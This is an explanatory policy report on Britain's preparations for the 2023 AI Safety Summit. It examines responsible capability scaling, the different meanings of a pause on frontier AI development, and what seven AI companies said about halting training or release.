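# Responsible Capability Scaling and the Question of a Pause in Britain's Preparations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit

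## What was Britain preparing for, and what kinds of halt were being discussed?

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park, north-west of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments, leading AI companies, academics and civil society groups met to discuss frontier AI, the government's term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published five days before the summit opened, describes safety processes for companies that develop such models. The first, responsible capability scaling, includes being ready to pause development or deployment when safeguards agreed in advance are missing. Seven months earlier, the signatories of an open letter had demanded a much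 larger pause, applying to every developer at once. Whether the government ever considered that larger pause depends on what counts as a pause and what counts as considering one, and people in 2023 used both terms loosely.

Rishi Sunak was Prime Minister, and Michelle Donelan, his Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, headed the department responsible for AI policy. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, represented Sunak in the preparations. The government's technical expertise was in the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had £100 million of funding and was led by the investor Ian Hogarth. Its job was to evaluate the risks of the most capable models, and it later became the AI Safety Institute. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, records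 that Clifford also joined the Taskforce as vice-chair, to link its work to the summit.

### From the white paper to the summit

On 29 March 2023 the government published a white paper that proposed five principles for regulating AI and a way to monitor its risks. Donelan (2023), in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, presented AI to the House of Commons as a source of growth, better jobs and new discoveries. The same day Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on developing advanced AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the letter, dates it 22 March.

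Ten weeks later Sunak announced the summit. He had met the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May, and the government's press release of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, includes approving statements from the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic. Officials also noted in the release that dozens of experts had compared the danger from AI to that of pandemics and nuclear weapons a week earlier. They proposed only that countries, companies and researchers agree safety measures "to evaluate and monitor" the most significant risks, and they did not mention stopping development.

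The next step came from Washington. On 21 July President Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the White House fact sheet in an archive of AI policy documents, lists eight of them. The companies promised to

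- test their systems internally and externally before release;
- share information on managing risks;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numerical values that training produces and that make up the core of a model;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways of marking AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on societal risks;
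- build AI systems that help with major social problems.

None of the eight commitments requires a company to stop because of a test result, so a company could keep them all without ever interrupting a training run. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, and the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The UK government traced six of the nine processes in the October paper to these July commitments. Responsible capability scaling was not one of the six, so readiness to pause went beyond what the companies had promised.

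Preparations in Britain sped up after that. On 24 August the government announced the venue and month of the summit (Bletchley Park, 2023). On 4 September it opened formal talks with other countries and with developers, and published five objectives, one of which concerned the measures individual organisations should take. Donelan asked leading developers the same month to publish their safety policies. Speaking at Bletchley Park on 25 September, she predicted "some sort of agreement" among nations, and with companies, on what the government called responsible capability scaling (LBC, *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’ at summit*, 2023).

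The companies' policies and the government's paper appeared together on 27 October. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* notes that Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute the day before. At the summit on 1 and 2 November, the participating countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers later described it to Parliament as an initial, mutual understanding of frontier AI and its risks.

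### What the open letter asked for

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. Training is the computation that produces a model, so the demand did not affect existing products, and the signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

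The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months but named no maximum and no event that would end it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would jointly write safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not make resumption depend on completing those protocols, although that could be read as the natural end point. They also gave no measure of power, such as an amount of computation or a test score, by which a laboratory could tell whether its next model was powerful enough to be covered, and no date by which a voluntary pause would count as having failed.

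The signatories argued that developers should build powerful systems only once there is good reason to think that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Systems with larger potential effects would require stronger reasons. The signatories said laboratories were instead racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. They quoted OpenAI's statement that it might "at some point" be important for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of computing power, and said that point had arrived. Their precedents for holding back a technology were human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give organisms such as viruses new or stronger properties.

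The principle of building only with evidence of safety set a condition that a developer could in theory meet. The six-month pause, however, would have stopped every developer above the threshold, including one with excellent evidence. Much of the later argument about responsible scaling was about this difference.

### Where responsible scaling policies came from

The term "responsible scaling policy" came into use in September 2023. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, put a policy under that name into effect on 19 September. METR, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) on 26 September. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework, and METR attributed much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research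 Center. METR defined such a policy as one that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until the protections improve. "Scaling" here covers any increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better methods. METR wanted every policy to name the dangerous capabilities that mark a limit, the tests that would detect them and the protections they require. It also wanted each policy to commit the developer to a response that includes readiness to pause, and to give outsiders some means of checking compliance.

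The British government was close to this work. Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. Anthropic listed emerging UK policy proposals among its influences, and METR pointed its readers to a speech by Donelan on responsible scaling. Donelan used the phrase "responsible capability scaling" in her remarks at Bletchley Park, a day before the date on METR's post. The government, Anthropic and METR therefore seem to have been working out the language at about the same time, rather than officials simply copying a company's idea into their October paper.

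### Three kinds of halt

A responsible scaling policy contains a conditional pause. The developer sets a risk threshold in advance, which is a risk assessment result that requires specified safeguards, or mitigations. If it reaches the threshold without those safeguards, it stops. The open letter's main demand was a general pause, or moratorium, and its fallback was a government-ordered halt.

| | Conditional pause | General pause | Government-ordered halt |
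|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One developer, under its own policy | Developers together | A public authority |
| What triggers it | The developer reaches a risk threshold without the agreed mitigations | A joint decision to stop above some level, whatever any one developer's tests show | Grounds that the authority or the law lays down; in the open letter, developers' failure to pause quickly |
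| Whom it covers | That developer alone | Every developer training above the level | One developer, or all those within the authority's reach |
| How long it lasts | As long as the mitigations take | An agreed period; in the open letter, at least six months | As long as the order stands |
| What ends it | The mitigations are in place, or the developer finds that its test was too cautious | The period runs out or the parties agree to resume; the open letter has no end condition | The authority lifts the order, or the order expires |

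Anthropic's first policy shows how a conditional halt works. The company promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that accounts for better training methods. If a test raised a warning and the safeguards for the next level of risk were not ready, staff would stop training and investigate. Training could resume if the company either established that the test had been too conservative and wrote a better one, or defined the next safety level and put in place the measures for containing a model at that level. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting a separate trust. Anthropic still set the threshold, ran the test, interpreted the result and could amend the rule. Outsiders could criticise its decisions, but the policy gave them no power to impose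 a pause.

A halt can also apply to either deployment or development. METR gave the example of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer that could not prevent users from getting such help would have to avoid deploying the model, even internally. If the developer could not protect the weights from theft, it would have to secure them as far as possible and build no more models with that ability until its security improved. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

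The obvious weakness of a conditional pause is that rivals carry on. METR acknowledged that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones moved as fast as they could. It suggested that a developer that had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive advocacy for regulation, might in some scenarios continue, provided it told its employees, board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A general pause deals with competition by including everyone, but everyone must agree to it and someone must be able to verify compliance. It also holds back developers whose models may pose no serious danger. A conditional pause spares those developers but depends entirely on tests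 that detect the danger in time, and METR described the science behind such tests as very new.

A public authority could order either kind of stop. The moratorium in the open letter would be an order with the same coverage as a general pause. METR hoped for regulation under which authorities would require tests for dangerous capabilities and restrict a system when nothing else could contain the risk. Such an order would have the same trigger as a conditional pause. On 26 October 2023, the day before the British paper came out, METR edited its post because readers worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could achieve an immediate one globally and reliably. A minister's remark for or against "a pause" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which arrangement the minister meant.

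### What "considered" can mean

The claim that the government considered a pause is just as loose. It could mean that a minister dismissed the idea in public. Speeches, interviews and parliamentary answers are good evidence of that, and of the government's stated position on a given day. They do not show that anyone had studied the question, because a minister can reject a proposal that no official has written about.

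The claim that officials internally appraised a moratorium is stronger and needs different evidence. That evidence would be advice that treated a moratorium as an option, assessed its drawbacks, the legal powers it would need and the chance that other countries would join, and ended with a recommendation. Governments seldom publish such advice at the time, so its absence from the public record is only weak evidence that officials never wrote any. Still, anyone who claims they did has no published advice to cite.

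Organisers could also have tabled a pause by making it an objective of the summit, the subject of a session or a line in a draft text for countries to negotiate. The published programme and objectives show whether a pause was on the formal agenda, but not what came up in private talks with governments and companies beforehand. Tabling a pause would not imply support for it, since a host may put a proposal on the agenda to see it fail.

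Finally, participants may have raised a pause themselves, whether or not the hosts wanted the subject discussed. The main evidence is the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which contains summaries of the first day's roundtables, each prepared in discussion with that roundtable's chair. Britain published the summaries as Chair of the summit and stated that they were not a government policy document. If a summary mentions a pause, someone at the roundtable probably raised it, but the mention doesn't establish the government's own view.

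## What did the October 2023 paper ask developers to do?

No company had to follow the paper of 27 October. The UK government called it a "potential menu" for a very small number of organisations at the cutting edge of AI, and told readers not to treat it as government policy "that must be enacted". The government wrote that it was neither suggesting nor mandating any particular combination of measures, that developers were best placed to judge which measures applied to them, and that some measures might prove infeasible or undesirable.

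The paper offers 42 practices, grouped under nine processes. Seven of the practices fall under responsible capability scaling, and one of those is about preparing to pause. Much of the advice is worded as instructions. "Prepare to pause training runs", for example, looks like a rule when quoted alone, but the explanations under the instructions often switch to "may" or "could".

Outsiders soon used the paper as a standard all the same. *AI Safety Policies*, a rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues written just before the summit, described the 42 practices as policies that frontier companies "should be following" and scored six companies against them. *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), called the government's list the most detailed guidance then available from an authoritative source. Officials had partly invited this by also offering the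 paper as a guide to "what good policy might look like".

In the paper's acknowledgements, officials thanked about ten organisations and academics for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and suggesting practices. Among them were the Alignment Research Center, where the idea of responsible scaling policies took shape, and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the best-known call for a moratorium, the open letter in March. The companies that were about to publish safety policies also saw the document in advance. The institute was therefore in contact with the people drafting the paper, but the acknowledgements do not attribute particular suggestions to anyone, so they do not show whether it proposed including a general pause or whether officials rejected one.

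### From risk assessment to staged release

Responsible capability scaling covers development as well as release. The UK government reasoned that a dangerous model can do harm before any customer uses it if it leaks, is stolen, or something goes wrong while the developer's own staff are using it. The first practice is therefore to assess risks before training a model and again before deploying it, and to keep monitoring afterwards. The assessment should try to cover every plausible and consequential risk, including unlikely but severe harms. Developers would draw on test results, experience with earlier models, current research, outside experts and audits of training data. They would also consider the model's potential benefits. They might need to reassess a model after a substantial change, such as giving it access to new tools.

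The developer carries out this assessment of its own product. In *Figuring on Biggering*, an essay from the week of the summit, Stilgoe argued that proposals for responsible capability scaling could not be trusted to produce an honest assessment of AI risk. The officials' main answer to that kind of objection is the seventh practice, on accountability and outside verification.

The second practice is to set risk thresholds. A developer first decides which outcome it wants to avoid, for example deploying a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. It then translates that outcome into specific, testable observations. Officials wanted these to be clear enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether the model had met the threshold. The developer can then decide on its response ahead of time, and outsiders can check whether it did what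 it said it would.

Officials thought tests alone would not be enough, because the science of evaluation was so young that no set of predefined observations was likely to catch all the identified risks reliably. Developers could therefore also consider surprising behaviour found in exploratory work, expert forecasts, and information from other companies. This is sensible, but it makes agreement harder, because two careful people can interpret a forecast differently. Officials also expected developers to refine their thresholds periodically, but did not say that developers must keep a threshold unchanged once a model is approaching it.

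A developer could reduce the danger of "overshooting" by setting its thresholds conservatively and adding lower buffer thresholds. Crossing a buffer triggers action early, so that safeguards are in place when the model nears the level that matters. Developers might publish their thresholds and set them in consultation with outsiders, including government authorities, because the risks would fall on the rest of society.

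Officials did not suggest how much risk is too much, which left developers a lot of room to decide for themselves. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tried to derive a number from other industries. They cited a survey of the maximum risk that regulators and other bodies tolerate for accidents killing at least 1,000 people. The limits ranged from one such accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the loosest of these limits in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The researchers tentatively proposed that companies set a high-risk threshold within that range, measured before any safeguards, and an earlier threshold about a hundred times lower. They thought that a government body or an industry association should eventually standardise the thresholds. They acknowledged that probabilities this small are hard to estimate for a technology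 with almost no accident record, and suggested using qualitative thresholds as well.

The third practice is for a developer to commit in advance, for each threshold, to proceed with certain steps of development or deployment only if specific mitigations are in place. After applying them, the developer assesses the remaining risk, because the agreed mitigations may prove too weak for the model it has built. It might, for instance, accept a risk only after reducing it to "as low as reasonably practicable". Officials wanted developers to tell the relevant government authorities when a model meets a threshold and which mitigations they propose. Developers would inform governments again before deployment, after applying the mitigations and reassessing the risk.

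The fourth practice fits the mitigations to the stage that the model has reached. The stages are

- continued training;
- small-scale deployment, such as use by the developer's own staff;
- large-scale deployment, such as public access through an API, an interface that lets customers query a model running on the developer's computers;
- giving the model wider powers, such as tools or internet access;
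- irreversible deployment, such as open-sourcing, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

A developer would release a model in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones, so that it can notice harm early enough to limit it. Officials added that merely possessing some models may be dangerous, because the developer may be unable to prevent the weights from being stolen. A threshold for such a model might require stronger security before even the developer's own staff use it.

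### Preparing to pause

The fifth practice contains only two sentences on pausing. The UK government advises developers to prepare to pause training runs, or to reduce access to deployed models, if they reach risk thresholds without the promised mitigations. It adds that this preparation may involve warning existing customers that their access could be reduced and making contingency plans to limit the disruption. A further paragraph under the same heading concerns open-sourcing. It belongs there because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it, and users may be able to remove the safeguards. Officials also note that open models benefit researchers, and that in some cases these benefits might outweigh the risks.

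The advice in the fifth practice is narrower than the heading above it. The heading refers to a pause in "development and/or deployment", while the advice mentions training runs and reduced access. It does not clearly cover other ways of making a model more capable, such as connecting it to new software tools. Reducing access also does not necessarily mean ending it.

The fifth practice asks developers only to prepare to pause, so on its own, a developer could meet it with a contingency plan and a letter to customers. The commitment to stop comes from the third practice, under which a developer proceeds only with the mitigations in place. Together the two practices amount to a conditional pause, and neither concerns stopping the whole industry.

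Officials left the management of the pause almost entirely to the developer. They did not say who declares it, so a company could let its head of product decide and still claim to be following the advice. They also set no minimum or maximum length, and did not say when a developer should give up on a model it cannot make safe. The pause presumably lasts until the missing mitigations are ready. METR had been more explicit a month earlier, when it asked whether a developer was prepared to pause until its protective measures had "sufficiently improved".

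The paper leaves the decision to resume just as open. The reassessment of residual risk would be an obvious condition for resuming, since it is meant to show whether the safeguards work, but the developer conducts it too. Officials did not ask for an outside body, or even a different part of the company, to approve the decision.

The fifth practice also does not mention competitors, although METR had already considered the risk that they would carry on during a pause. Anderson-Samways and colleagues worried that customers would leave a responsible company that had paused for a less responsible one that had not. They suggested that a company that crosses an important threshold may need to inform the others, which may then need to pause their own training runs and check. One developer's test result could therefore lead to pauses across the industry. That would come closer to a general pause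 than anything in the government's text, although it would still depend on evidence of danger.

The same researchers listed preparing to pause among the few recommendations they considered essential if a scaling policy was to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. They made the selection informally. Four researchers each chose six of the 27 detailed recommendations they found in the government's guidance on scaling, and they kept those that at least half of them had chosen. They argued that delay is expensive and that a company that has not prepared for it will be less willing to stop. They proposed, for example, that service agreements with business customers allow for emergency pauses, which goes further than the government's suggestion of a warning.

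Companies were slow to work out these details. Two years after the summit, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for its policy on halting development. The assessors found its commitment to pause clear, but wanted thresholds that would make the decision unambiguous and a process for carrying it out.

### Information sharing and outside checks

The sixth practice is to share details of risk assessments and mitigations with government authorities and other AI companies. The UK government suggested regular updates on which tests a developer runs on which models, which experts it relies on, how it monitors its safeguards, and which teams are involved, with extra updates after major developments. Recipients could then judge whether a company managed risk adequately, learn what good practice looks like and recommend improvements. Commercially sensitive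 material would get some protection. A company might learn from these updates that a competitor had met a threshold, but officials did not say they expected it to slow down in response.

The seventh practice fills some of the gaps in the fifth by asking developers to commit to clear processes for ensuring that the right action follows when a model meets a threshold. These might include board approval of the scaling policy and named individuals responsible for key decisions. A decision to pause is surely a key decision, so a developer that followed this advice would have someone responsible for it. Officials also wanted internal checks and balances, with separate roles in risk management, and verification mechanisms, such as record-keeping and independent audits, to give outsiders more confidence that the company is carrying out its policy.

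An auditor can discover that a company ignored its own threshold, and publicity might embarrass the company into stopping. But officials did not specify who would appoint the auditor or when the audit would happen, and they gave the auditor no power over the training run. Anderson-Samways and colleagues argued that outside verification should begin when a model first substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, and should cover the individual test results as well as the methods. An annual audit could easily come too late to check the model it was meant for.

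### A hypothetical training run

To see how the practices fit together, suppose a developer fears its next model could help criminals break into computer networks. It collects 40 intrusion tasks that normally require an expert, then sets its risk threshold at 20 tasks solved (50%) and a buffer threshold at 12 (30%). It ties the risk threshold to a mitigation, a security upgrade to protect the model's weights, and commits not to train beyond that threshold until the upgrade is finished.

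Before starting the training run, the developer would assess the risks and test earlier or comparable models to see how the ability to break into networks grows with model size. It would also give the relevant government authorities an outline of the planned model and explain why it considers the run safe enough.

At the first checkpoint the model solves 14 of the 40 tasks, or 35%, which is two tasks above the buffer and six below the risk threshold. Training can continue, but the developer would now take the steps it had attached to the buffer, most obviously speeding up the security upgrade. The UK government also advised developers to update authorities during training at each evaluation checkpoint, so officials would learn of the result. It is less clear whether crossing a buffer calls for the separate notice that is due when a model meets a risk threshold, though a cautious developer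 would send one.

At the second checkpoint the model solves 22 tasks, or 55%, and the upgrade is unfinished. The model has met the risk threshold before the mitigation is in place, which is the situation the fifth practice describes. The developer would follow its plan and pause the run. It would tell the authorities that the model had met the threshold and how the developer proposed to reduce the risk. If it had already given some customers early access, it would cut that access back, as it had warned them it might.

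The model could still do harm during the pause. Its weights can solve 22 expert intrusion tasks, and they are stored on computers whose security the developer itself considers inadequate. Officials recognised that possessing a model can be dangerous, yet the fifth practice does not advise developers to isolate or delete a paused model's weights. It would be sensible to add METR's advice for a comparable case, which was to secure the weights as far as possible.

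After the upgrade, the developer would assess the remaining risk. It might find that the new security is good enough against ordinary criminals but not against a hostile state, and decide on further measures. If satisfied, it would restart the run on its own authority. Before releasing the finished model, it would inform governments again, then begin with a small or reversible deployment.

In this case the buffer gave too little warning. It lay eight tasks below the risk threshold, and the model gained eight tasks between consecutive checkpoints. A buffer works only if the developer can finish its mitigations before a model that has reached the buffer reaches the threshold. The developer could have set the buffer lower, tested more often, or completed the upgrade before training began. Officials recommended "deliberately conservative" thresholds but gave no method for deciding how far below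 them to set a buffer.

Forty tasks are also a small sample. If they are a random selection from all the intrusion tasks that matter, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. The model's true success rate might be 45%, and an executive with a release date to meet could argue that it had not reached the threshold. The developer can prevent that argument by defining the threshold as the score on these 40 tasks, because 22 successes are clearly more than the required 20. It is harder to guard against an executive who proposes to "refine" the threshold by raising it to 60%. Requiring the board to approve changes as well as the original policy might prevent this, but officials left that choice to the company.

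### Other passages on stopping

The chapter on testing added to the advice on stopping in the chapter on scaling. In it, the UK government suggested that evaluations at fixed checkpoints during training could inform decisions about "whether to pause or adjust" the process. Because a pause here does not depend on a formal threshold, a worrying result that nobody had anticipated could be reason enough. This gives the developer more freedom to be cautious, but also to explain the result away.

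Testing would continue after release, especially when a major update made earlier results out of date. Depending on the results, a developer might improve the safeguards, tighten security, temporarily limit access, or roll back the deployment. Officials also suggested that a developer delay a release until tools for defending against the model's harms are ready. They gave the example of software that social media platforms use to find material depicting child sexual abuse. Such a delay depends on whether the rest of society is ready for the model, and the people who need the tools may work for other companies.

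The paper's fullest advice on stopping is in its chapter on misuse. For cases of egregious, widespread or consistent harm, officials recommended that developers build the technical means to quickly roll a model back to an earlier version or withdraw it. They suggested periodic rehearsals, and warnings to users, particularly where a model is used in settings where a failure could endanger people. They also said it may help to clarify who must approve a rollback or withdrawal, which kinds of misuse would justify it, and how quickly it should happen. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues judged that none of the six companies' policies met this practice.

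So officials had considered approvals and timing for withdrawing a product, but they did not repeat the point for interrupting a training run. They suggested that a developer's arrangements for misuse could draw on those in its scaling policy, so a company might reasonably use one chain of command for both. But the misuse chapter deals mainly with models that customers reach through an API, which the developer can switch off. It offers little help with a model whose weights are already public, and it does not address a model still in training.

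### Could a government refuse or stop a run?

One passage comes close to a licensing system. Before training, the UK government advised, developers should share high-level details of certain models with the relevant authorities and justify why the run does not pose an unacceptable risk. The justification could include

- a description of the model, its intended uses and its training data;
- the maximum amount of computing power, where the computers are and who provides them;
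- evidence from smaller models that the full run will not be too dangerous;
- the developer's risk assessments and mitigations, with an overall argument that the run is safe enough to carry out;
- plans for testing, and predictions of dangerous capabilities.

Officials gave the authority no decision to make, although all this information would include much of what it needed for one. They defined a relevant government authority as a national body or intergovernmental organisation with a mandate "to receive information" from frontier developers. The developer does not have to wait for a reply, and there is no procedure for an authority that finds the justification unconvincing. Some of these authorities might not exist yet, since officials described the appropriate institutions as still under consideration.

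The later chapters do not add such a power. In them, governments mainly receive reports on incidents, vulnerabilities and suspicious users. Officials wrote that test results could help governments make informed decisions about regulating a model, and that full reporting would enable "robust government oversight" of high-risk development. A government that wanted to stop a run because of those reports would need legal powers from elsewhere. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation, the government told existing regulators to regulate the use of AI lightly and, unlike the European Union, chose not to regulate the development of frontier models.

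The Future of Life Institute reached a similar verdict in its *FLI Governance Scorecard Figure* (2023), published three days after the paper. It gave the British paper credit for proposing specific safety measures, even though nobody could enforce them. It gave none for requiring registration, outside audits, proof of safety from developers, numerical limits on risk, liability for harm or limits on computing power. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy received the same marks. The British paper got no credit for proof of safety because it only advised developers to justify a run in advance, and the institute was asking whether a proposal obliges them to provide evidence. Under the institute's own alternative, developers would have to satisfy government-appointed experts before they could proceed.

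The institute had an interest in the comparison, because its scorecard also gave its own proposal a very high score. On the legal point, however, the text supports the institute. Reading "justify" to mean that officials would approve or reject training runs adds a government-ordered halt that the text does not contain.

### Did the government put this process first?

Responsible capability scaling is the first of nine processes, which the UK government said are "not listed in order of importance" but grouped by theme. Scaling comes first as a general framework that makes use of many of the other processes. Next come the six that many companies had accepted in July, followed by two that officials added.

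The UK government gave responsible capability scaling six pages in the paginated edition of the paper, more than any other process, which is better evidence than the numbering that scaling mattered to the government. The press release of the same day also begins its account of the paper with scaling, then lists hacking tests and labels for AI-generated content under "other suggestions". It describes scaling as a new framework that several firms were "already putting into action". That description was generous, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that only Anthropic had published such a policy.

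The release also simplified the pause. It said firms would set out in advance the level of dangerous capabilities at which they "would slow or, in fact, pause" until they had better safety mechanisms. The fifth practice does not mention slowing down. The paper makes the pause depend on both a threshold and a missing safeguard, whereas a journalist reading only the release could think that a dangerous capability was enough. The release is clearer than the paper about when the pause would end.

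The framework was still not a requirement. In the release's notes, the government repeated that the processes are not policy that must be enacted, and in the main text it presented innovation as their central concern. It gave responsible capability scaling the most prominence among the measures, but declined to rank or impose any of them. It gave the pause much less prominence. Donelan, Hogarth and a representative of BCS, the professional body for computing, all commented in the release, and none of them mentioned stopping.

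## What did the companies say about stopping, and did it last?

### The September request

Donelan wrote to companies in September 2023 to ask about stopping, a month before the government published any advice on the subject. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reproduces her department's questions above the company's replies. On responsible capability scaling, officials asked for any draft or enacted policy on how the company decides to develop and deploy increasingly capable systems. They wanted it to include the conditions under which the company would think it "unsafe to continue AI deployment (or, as appropriate development)" or would disclose the risk, for instance to governments.

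So officials were asking each company what would trigger a conditional pause on its own systems, not what might justify stopping every developer at once. They mentioned deployment first and development only in brackets, and several companies answered only about release.

The other eight areas matched the remaining processes in the October paper. They were model evaluations and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), information sharing, security, reports of vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated material, research on risks, monitoring of misuse, and controls on training data. Google DeepMind (2023) said the request covered seven areas, while Microsoft counted nine. The companies may have received different versions of the request, but DeepMind covered all nine subjects, two of them in one section.

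Companies did not have to reply. TechInformed reported that Donelan, in a speech before the summit, "invited" developers to put forward their plans for responsible capability scaling. At least one company answered early. Anthropic notes in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* that it had also given its answers in a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before officials published their own paper.

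The UK government described the recipients only as "several leading AI companies". *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), names Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These are the seven companies that had made the voluntary commitments at the White House in July, counting DeepMind as part of Google. MIRI is a non-profit that favours an indefinite halt to progress towards AI smarter than humans.

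Reports differ on how many of the seven companies answered. Six published their policies on 27 October, and Inflection followed three days later. A Press Association story, LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023), counted six on the morning of 27 October, and the UK government named the same six in its press release that day. MIRI called Inflection a late addition to the list, and Inflection (2023) dated its policy 30 October, two days before the summit. The government's page of company policies nevertheless lists all seven under the date of 27 October, and the summit website, in the UK government's *Policy Updates*, also links to seven.

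### What the seven companies promised

Only Anthropic committed to stop training under certain conditions. OpenAI, Microsoft and Inflection described checks that could delay a release, while Amazon and DeepMind gave no conditions for stopping training or release. Meta had not published a scaling policy.

| Company | Thresholds | What a bad result would stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None; it compared a model's risk with that of internet access alone | No halting condition | Not stated |
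| Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* | Levels of capability, each with its own safety measures | Further scaling, release, or both | Anthropic; its board approves changes to the policy |
| Google DeepMind | None yet; it was exploring categories of risk | No halting condition | An internal council recommends whether to proceed |
| Inflection | Internal standards for evaluations | Public launch | An in-house safety team |
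| Meta | No scaling policy published | No scaling policy published | No scaling policy published |
| Microsoft | Capability thresholds agreed with OpenAI | Release, pending a review | A joint board with OpenAI |
| OpenAI (2023) | A capability threshold for the joint board; its own policy was unfinished | Release, pending the board's approval | The joint board, for release only |

Anthropic had adopted a responsible scaling policy in September. It told the government that perhaps the most notable part was its commitment to pause scaling, delay deployment, or do both whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures. Version 1.0 of the policy sorts models into AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials, and requires stricter precautions for more capable models. Anthropic was adopting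 these rules unilaterally and said it wanted every frontier developer to have rules of this kind.

OpenAI was still writing its policy. In its answer to the government, it first called this a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" and later changed the name to "Preparedness Framework". It avoided the word "scaling" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it much larger. OpenAI planned to track risks from cyberattacks, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomous behaviour. It promised "a spectrum of actions" against catastrophic outcomes but did not say whether these would include a pause.

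OpenAI already had a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve any decision by either company to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. OpenAI acknowledged that the board dealt only with deployment, and not with earlier decisions such as whether to train a model of a given scale. OpenAI could therefore finish training a dangerous model before the board had anything to approve. Neither company's description of the board mentioned a model that the board had refused.

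Microsoft relied on the same board and referred the government to OpenAI's unfinished policy for the rest. It added a second review, covering the model as built into a product. Its support for a globally coordinated licensing regime, covering both the development and the deployment of highly capable models, is more relevant to halts, because an authority that can refuse a licence can stop a developer. That is more than the British government was proposing. Microsoft did not say so explicitly, and wrote about assessing good practice and sharing information with regulators so that they could act quickly.

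Google DeepMind gave the most detailed account of a system it did not yet have. Before training, staff would compare the planned model's expected performance with that of earlier models and assign it to a risk category, with some margin for error. During training, they would check that its performance did not greatly exceed the forecast. Afterwards, they would apply the safeguards for its category, and an expert committee would have to review any request to relax them. This resembles the government's scheme of thresholds and mitigations in most respects, but DeepMind did not say what would happen if a model far outperformed its forecast during training. It wrote that some models might need mitigations during training, which suggests adding safeguards while the run continues.

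DeepMind also had a Responsibility and Safety Council of senior leaders, which recommended whether to proceed with developing or deploying a model. The council could presumably recommend stopping, but DeepMind named no result that would require it to. The company thought existing models were unlikely to need the new methods. It also pointed out that deciding what performance is "safe enough" is a value judgement, which someone has to make legitimately. That is a reasonable objection to a company setting its own limits, but it does not explain why the company should have none in the meantime.

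Inflection promised a "disciplined, phased approach", making its models larger while checking at each step that they were safe. The only consequence it set for a failed check was that the model could not launch, so it did not commit to stop making larger models. Its safety team did not answer to the product or technical teams, and could make decisions that might delay a launch or scrap a feature. The standards it listed covered harmful information, hateful conduct and explicit material, which are mostly problems with what a chatbot tells its users. Tests for biological and other catastrophic risks were still at an early stage.

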